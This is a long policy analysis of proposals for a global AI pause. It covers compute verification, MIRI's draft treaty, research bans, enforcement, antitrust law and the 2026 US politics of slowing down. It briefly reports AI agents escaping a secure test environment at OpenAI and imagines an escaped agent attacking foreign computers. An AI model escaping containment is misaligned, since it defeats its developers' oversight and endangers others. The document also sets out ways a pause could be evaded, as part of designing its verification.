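A site with 1,000 H100s could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks, although its cooling equipment would look unremarkable from above.

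Electricity records have the same weakness. A data center uses a lot of power day and night, but so do paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of these.

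All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government secretly running a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s at a disguised or underground site. The best chance of finding one might be a report from one of the researchers, technicians or suppliers it would need.

### The terms of MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft international agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed plan for a worldwide halt. It would regulate AI training runs according to their size, and a technical body would organise inspections. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council.

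| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

To train a model in the middle range, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical systems and self-driving cars, even above the main limit. Many earlier proposals left open whether post-training counts as training, but this one covers it with a separate limit for existing models.

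Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Anyone who stayed below the limit would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger groups, but the proposal's timetable allows two years to find the smallest of these. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

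Chips inside the monitored facilities could keep running existing models. Inspectors would watch the chips in person and through tamper-proof cameras, and measure their power use and network traffic. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory, and members would normally not sell them to countries outside the agreement.

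A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, which would give access to the site within 24 hours. The Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies. The treaty banning chemical weapons also provides for short-notice inspections, but no country has ever requested one.

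The agreement would have no end date, and its members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Before then, governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. These withdrawal terms are stricter than those of earlier arms treaties because a country that left with its chips could start a banned training run at once.

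### Checking what the chips are doing

Under a pause, inspectors at a monitored data center would have to distinguish running an old model, which would be legal, from training a large new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to do this when the suspected violator is a major government willing to spend billions of dollars.

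One method works like an audit. The data center keeps a record of every job its chips have run, and inspectors repeat a sample of those jobs elsewhere to check the records. They then add up the unconfirmed chip-hours. If there are too few for a banned training run, the data center has complied. But inspectors need the code and the model's weights to repeat a job, and these may be among a country's most valuable secrets, so the work would have to be done in a data center that both sides trusted.

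Another method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out mostly text. Engineers could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could still run an existing model but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and most of the equipment already exists. However, slow connections would also hinder permitted work with images and video, and researchers are finding ways to train models over slower connections.

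The most flexible method would put a small secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record the chip's work or block the chip from taking part in a banned run. Scher and Thiergart rated this and dozens of other methods, including those below.

| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips' owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
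| Inspectors count chips in declared data centers | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that show their location by how fast they answer distant servers | High | 2–4 years |
| Licences that let existing chips run for a limited time | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Cases that destroy a chip if someone tampers with it | Medium | 1–5 years |
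| Secure processors that monitor or restrict each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

A "high" rating means that engineers basically know how to build the method, and a "medium" rating means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. A method rated "high" could still miss violations, as the limits of satellite images show.

The ratings also assume that governments around the world want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that they can easily find thousands of people to do the work. Scher and Thiergart call these "very optimistic assumptions" and have low confidence in most of the estimates. A government that wanted to start a pause next month would have to rely on the methods near the top of the table, which need a lot of physical access and reveal little about what the chips are computing.

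The expected waits have not shrunk much since. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues still expected secure monitoring built into chips to take another two to five years, because they knew of no significant progress in the previous year.

Work published in 2026 has added more proposals than test results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to compare these records with what the operator declared, and the method does not address undeclared chips. Clymer's classifier and Epoch AI's search for chip owners are small trials on real data, but neither faced an opponent trying to cheat.

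Ordinary inspection has the longest record. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras to watch nuclear sites, and American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits under a missile treaty that took effect in 1994. These examples show that rival governments will sometimes accept intrusive checks. They are weaker evidence that the checks would work for AI, because AI hardware, unlike missiles, can be switched from a legal use to a banned one by loading new software.

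### The compute pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these methods into a "Compute Pause Button". Joep Meindertsma, a co-author, works with PauseAI. The proposal would stop training runs above a limit such as 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, by controlling chips in three ways.

- **Technical containment.** Chips would have built-in limits on how much computation they could do, or would stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence.
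- **Traceability.** A worldwide register would follow each chip from the factory to its user, and sellers would have to check who their customers were.
- **Regulation.** Laws would restrict exports, limit how many chips factories could make and give officials the authority to enforce the rest.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. For example, a limit built into new chips would not stop a company that had bought old ones on the black market, and a register could reveal the purchase without preventing it. They also compare the whole system to income tax, where the law sets the rates, employers withhold the tax before paying workers, and auditors look for evasion afterwards.

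The "pause button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would have to be built before a government could use it to stop training at short notice. Most of their methods come from Scher and Thiergart's survey, and the hardware these require would take years to develop. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready, and they do not assume that governments currently want it. Their proposal is therefore mainly a plan to prepare for a pause.

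### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

Even if governments limit the compute used in training runs, models can become more capable as researchers find more efficient methods. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run at the limit achieves as much as one gᵗ times larger would have at the start. Scher and colleagues set g to 3, a value from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, which gives a factor of 27 after three years. A run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would then produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

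Better training methods also make a pause easier to evade. An unmonitored group of 16 H100s would at first need two years to match a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, but after three years of progress in methods it would need 27 days.

g may now be higher. Ajeya Cotra estimated that Anthropic's algorithms were improving two to three times as fast in 2026 as before. If progress everywhere sped up that much, a yearly factor of 3 would become 9 to 27. But a pause would stop many of the experiments behind this progress. The table shows how much difference g makes.

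| Speed of progress in training methods | Value of g | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 3 years | Time 16 H100s then need to match the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the 2024 estimate | 9 | 9 times | 729 times | 1 day |
| The 2024 estimate | 3 | 3 times | 27 times | 27 days |
| A third as fast | 1.44 | 1.4 times | 3 times | 8 months |
| A tenth as fast | 1.12 | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 17 months |

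These figures hold only if gains discovered in large training runs help small ones equally. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence against this from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much carries over to small runs. If a small run gained as much in two years as a large run gained in one, the three-year factor would be about 5 instead of 27.

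Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 7, a gain that would normally take roughly two years. Regulators might have no warning of another such discovery.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would let regulators lower the limit whenever a model reached the same test scores with less compute. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, regulators trying to keep capabilities from rising would have to cut MIRI's limit to about 4 × 10²² operations after three years and 10²² after a little over four. A group of 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in a week. Inspectors would then have to find clusters that small, and nobody knows how to do that.

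All this is a much bigger problem for a long pause than a short one. After one year at the 2024 rate, the limit would have lost two-thirds of its strength. Regulators could allow for that by starting with a limit one-third as high.

### Restricting research as well

Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt lasting decades must cover research. Their draft would ban work that makes general-purpose models substantially more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and ways to train models outside monitored sites. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish banned research. AI research for specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal if it did not also advance general abilities.

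Such a ban would be hard to enforce by monitoring computers. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and no known method could find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so someone doing secret research would eventually need a big data center to test them. Inspectors could check the training code there for unfamiliar methods.

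It may be easier to watch the researchers. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. He lists 28 ways to enforce a ban, several of which governments could use quickly:

- Rewards for whistleblowers, and asylum for them and their families.
- Interviews with researchers and officials.
- Signed statements from several employees that their company is obeying the ban.
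- Ordinary intelligence gathering.

Other methods on the list are more intrusive. Companies might have to install monitoring software on employees' work devices, submit research plans in advance or make staff work in secure buildings without their phones. Police could run sting operations. Officials could also use lie detector tests, although scientists have not shown that these tests are reliable.

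Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law. If progress slowed to a tenth of its former speed, training methods would improve only threefold in ten years. This estimate is speculative, and progress might slow less than effort does if the few people who carried on were unusually able or used powerful AI models.

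Enforcing a pause would restrict liberty considerably. Researchers could go to prison for work that is now legal and widely admired, and officials would have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to publish. Those decisions would be hard, since a better way to train a medical model might also improve a general one. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. Scher warns that bad governments could use these powers for political repression, and that well-meaning ones could suppress legitimate research by mistake.

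Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is "normally a bad idea". They argue that without a ban, training would become so efficient that governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which would be worse. They also think superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because ten people or fewer might control it. Restricting tens of thousands of researchers does seem better than monitoring everyone's computer, but if the ban slowed progress too little, governments might end up doing both.

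AI systems that do research themselves weaken the plan further. The draft lets companies keep running existing models, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that those models could do much to advance superintelligence. Since then, Anthropic's models have begun to speed up the company's research considerably. Once a model can do most of the research, a secret project needs only the model and some chips, and there may be no human researchers who could be interviewed or report the project.

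Inspectors would then have to check what people used existing models for. Scher suggests automated filters that scan everything users and models write for signs of banned research. With these filters, a ban that at first affected a few thousand specialists would affect anyone who used a chatbot. The filters would also miss any copy of a capable model running on hidden chips.

### Responding to a violation

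If inspectors discover a banned training run, someone still has to stop it. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, require the country to surrender chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data center. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of war.

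Governments have used similar measures to try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The threat of force is less credible against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, than against a small country. The Executive Council would need a consensus to act, so either country could block a finding against itself. The other could still attack on its own authority, but bombing a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could start a catastrophic war. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option that they left out of the draft. Each country would have kill switches that could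 permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. These would make cheating at monitored sites easier to punish, but they would also let a hostile government, or a hacker who gained control of them, cut off another country's AI services.

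## Whether companies and governments would agree

Inspections, chip registers and kill switches need the consent of the companies and countries they would restrain. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down together. Within a week they faced an antitrust lawsuit, and President Trump rejected the idea because he did not want China to catch up.

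### What the company heads said

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and three of his main rivals endorsed it the same day. Their replies show much less agreement than the headlines suggested. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) compares these replies with those of other executives.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. The slowdown he described results from a company doing its safety work properly, without any limit on speed itself. A few days earlier, his colleague Chris Lehane had gone further, writing that OpenAI would support international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

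Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". He had suggested over the summer that competitors spend a week or two examining each other's new models, because they understand the technology better than officials do and have a reason to report faults. Demis Hassabis thought that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia refused. Zuckerberg argued that every company already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely at its own pace, and faces "significant liability" if it does not. Huang said market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws".

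| Executive | Supports a coordinated slowdown? | Preferred arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Yes | National safety requirements, and joint work by companies with or without government help |
| Musk, xAI | Yes | Competitors test one another's models |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes, with details to settle | A standards body, probably funded by the industry |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing", but not under a few companies' control | Broad representation of countries, academia and other fields |
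| Zuckerberg, Meta | No | Each company sets its own pace |
| Huang, Nvidia | No | Each company releases products when it is confident in them |

Commercial interest could explain some of these positions. A strict limit on training would slow Nvidia's chip sales, and the companies that want to slow down together are among those with a lead to protect. But commercial interest does not explain every position, since Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's plan even though they compete fiercely with him.

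Meta's refusal matters most if Meta could overtake the others while they paused. They would then have a strong reason to resume, and a voluntary agreement would last only as long as Meta stayed behind.

The supporters also disagree about who should make the final decision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the proposals that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had published by mid-July. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start, and Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body that began with voluntary reviews. Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries as well as companies and use access to frontier models as leverage. All three would accept outside testing, but a ruling that a company had to follow under one scheme might be optional under another.

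### Why competition law may forbid an agreed slowdown

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own does not break this rule. For example, Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. The legal risk comes when rivals promise one another to hold back, because customers normally benefit when companies race to improve their products.

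On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed on a slowdown, largely through the statements of 12 September, and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, fears that AI could "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between companies control its safety. The plaintiffs say they would not object if the companies asked the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

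The case depends partly on whether an essay and three approving replies amount to an agreement. None of the replies that Huamani describes sets a rate of progress, a date or a model to hold back, so the companies can argue that they only expressed opinions. A detailed pacing agreement of the kind Amodei wants would be much easier for a plaintiff to prove.

Companies that agreed to pause might not be able to defend themselves under antitrust law by citing safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court refused to accept that competition itself threatened safety. An AI company could still argue that joint safety standards give customers a more reliable product, which is a benefit within the market, but it would have more trouble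 arguing that less competition reduces the risk of human extinction.

Antitrust experts disagree about how serious the obstacle is. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of them whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Some thought courts could already use the "rule of reason", under which judges weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. One objected that weighing safety against competition was beyond the agencies' expertise and might conflict with the 1978 ruling. Another warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that kept out competitors.

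A different panellist thought the best answer was for the government to regulate AI in advance. This would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that slow down on the government's orders do not need to agree with one another. Competition law is therefore an objection to a private slowdown but has little bearing on a pause that Congress imposes.

### Proposed remedies, and section 708

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman and Miller may both be right about sharing test methods or incident reports.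 A promise to delay a new model is legally riskier, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggested in August that companies make an agreement like those allowed under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. That section lets the president invite companies to form a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, and gives companies that follow it a legal defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

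Hammond's proposal, which Mowshowitz reproduces, is for companies to form a consortium with narrow antitrust protection. They would share safety and security practices, set standards, report incidents, and pay for an independent organisation to test models and monitor their internal use. The consortium would also enforce "a protocol for coordinated delays / slowdowns". Hammond prefers this approach because he expects AI research to become fully automated soon, which would leave little time to pass a new law.

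| Remedy | Who has to act | What companies gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing law | Nobody | Freedom to start at once | Fear of lawsuits may deter even lawful cooperation |
| Agency guidance, or a letter reviewing a specific plan | The Justice Department or the FTC | A good idea of whether the agency would sue | Customers and rivals can still sue |
| Section 708 agreement | The president and the attorney general | A defence against antitrust suits | The administration has to want a slowdown |
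| Exemption by statute | Congress | Protection for whatever the law covers | Slow to pass, and it could shelter a cartel |

Section 708 would solve the legal problem without action by Congress, but it depends on officials who have shown little sympathy. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

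The administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reports that the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which is more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of large companies, also call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

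These critics are reasonably worried that companies legally allowed to discuss delays could also use the meetings to discuss prices or products. The section 708 procedure reduces that risk by putting officials in charge of what the agreement covers. It also allows a government to end the slowdown by withdrawing its support.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump brought the heads of the main American AI companies to the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the accord does not deal specifically with systems that surpass all humans. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

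The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). As Zuckerberg described them to reporters, the companies would maintain internal controls that detect problems and carry out their own risk reviews. Outside auditors and evaluators would then examine their work, and each company's board would independently review the auditors' reports. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*).

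These accounts describe no limit on training, no test a model must pass and no speed limit. A company could therefore comply fully and still train its next model as fast as it liked. This helps explain why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is legally voluntary. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they receive and what it covers. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might still face an FTC case for deceiving its customers. But if the company chooses the auditor and the questions, it can easily keep its promise without uncovering any problems.

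Signatories and officials interpreted the accord differently. Amodei called it only a start, and in November he wrote that it had advocated steps similar to those in his own proposal for embedded evaluators. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but leaves their content open, so both men could cite it in support of their positions.

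### A divided administration and an inactive Congress

Trump has publicly opposed slowing down. He told reporters in September that the United States was leading China, that he wanted "to keep it that way", and that "very negative forces" were behind the opposition to AI. His administration has acted less consistently. It issued an order against Anthropic's models in June and had intervened again by mid-July, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials privately admitted to Axios that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

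This suggests that the administration will hold back a particular model if it sees an immediate danger, especially from hacking, but does not want a general rule that could slow the whole industry. This policy resembles an improvised conditional pause.

Five state legislators had asked for an agreed slowdown before Amodei did. They published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* on 3 September. The five were Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote the vetoed SB 1047.

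The lawmakers wanted frontier companies to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", and they wanted third parties to be able to verify that the companies kept to it. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not want the framework to replace state, federal or international measures.

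Bores and colleagues did not specify a speed, a threshold or a penalty, or mention antitrust law. Their letter gives the companies political encouragement but does not protect them from a lawsuit like the one subscribers filed 15 days later.

Neither of Sanders's two bills had become law by early December, nor had the Senate negotiators' draft. The draft would override state AI laws, possibly including those that Bores and colleagues sponsored. Even if Congress passed one of these bills, Trump could veto it.

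### Would China continue?

Trump argues that China would keep going if the United States slowed down, and many people who fear AI accept this argument. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, said in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) that slowing down works only if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too". He compared the present to the start of the nuclear arms race, whose consequences eventually frightened the rival countries into discussing limits. He thinks AI is heading the same way.

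The argument combines a prediction that China would continue with a judgement that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter, and why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, we should assume the United States would still control it. These questions weaken the case for racing whatever the risks, but they do not show that a Chinese lead would be harmless.

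China's government responded angrily to the September essay, in which Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world. It called the appeal "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve "no one's interests".

Guo complained about the hostility towards China, but did not say that China would refuse to slow down if the United States did. Beijing has had no clear public offer of that kind, since Trump opposes slowing down. Amodei's terms would be hard for China to accept, because he wants the United States to keep its lead while pacing and to maintain export controls on chips while negotiating. Beijing would see that as a request to help keep China behind. A country that is behind might still agree if it feared losing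 control of AI more than it resented being behind, or if it received something in return, such as access to chips. Hammond set the question of China aside until American companies had learned to cooperate.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

The United States and China have begun to talk. In September 2026, Trump hosted President Xi Jinping on a state visit. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November.

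| Meeting | What was discussed | Where the commitment appears |
|---|---|---|
| September | Regular talks on AI, and a hotline for incidents | The US government's announcements |
| November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November | Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent |

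*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives both leaders' versions of the November talks. The agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released afterwards, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Without a text, neither side can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement, and officials in each country can describe it differently at home.

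None of these items limits training or the speed of development. A hotline could still help. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. A hotline could also get the two governments used to exchanging sensitive information, which any agreed pause would require. The Cold War precedent is slightly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, though they had been negotiating the ban since 1958.

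### What the public and AI researchers want

Opinion polls find wide support for caution, but the size of the majority depends on what the question asks people to give up. The table summarizes questions from four surveys, all of which predate the Hugging Face attack.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | 64%: not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
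| Gallup, spring 2025, about 3,100 US adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or cut rules to go as fast as possible? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Gallup, same survey | Who should test AI systems for safety? | 72% said independent experts |
| Pew Research Center, published 2025, about 5,400 US adults and 1,000 AI experts | Is the greater worry that the government will regulate AI too little or too much? | Too little: 58% of the public, 56% of experts |
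| AI Impacts, autumn 2023, 2,778 AI researchers | What speed of AI progress over the next five years would make you most optimistic? | 35% slower, 27% the current speed, 38% faster |
| AI Impacts, same survey | Should society give AI safety research more priority? | 70% more |

The effect of wording is clearest in the researchers' answers, because the same group answered both questions. They were twice as likely to want more safety research as to want slower progress. Someone can support safety research without accepting any delay. The survey of researchers is three years old, though, and many may have changed their minds since.

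Comparisons between the public surveys are less reliable, because they asked different people at different times. Gallup's question is closest to pacing. 80 per cent chose to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development, but the alternative was to cut the rules, which few people like. The Future of Life Institute's question is closest to a moratorium. Its 64 per cent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was proved safe. The question also concerns a future technology, so the result does not show that a majority would stop the next ordinary training run.

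Politicians respond to how strongly voters feel as well as how many agree, and these questions do not measure strength of feeling. Campaigners are trying to turn general sympathy into political pressure. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.
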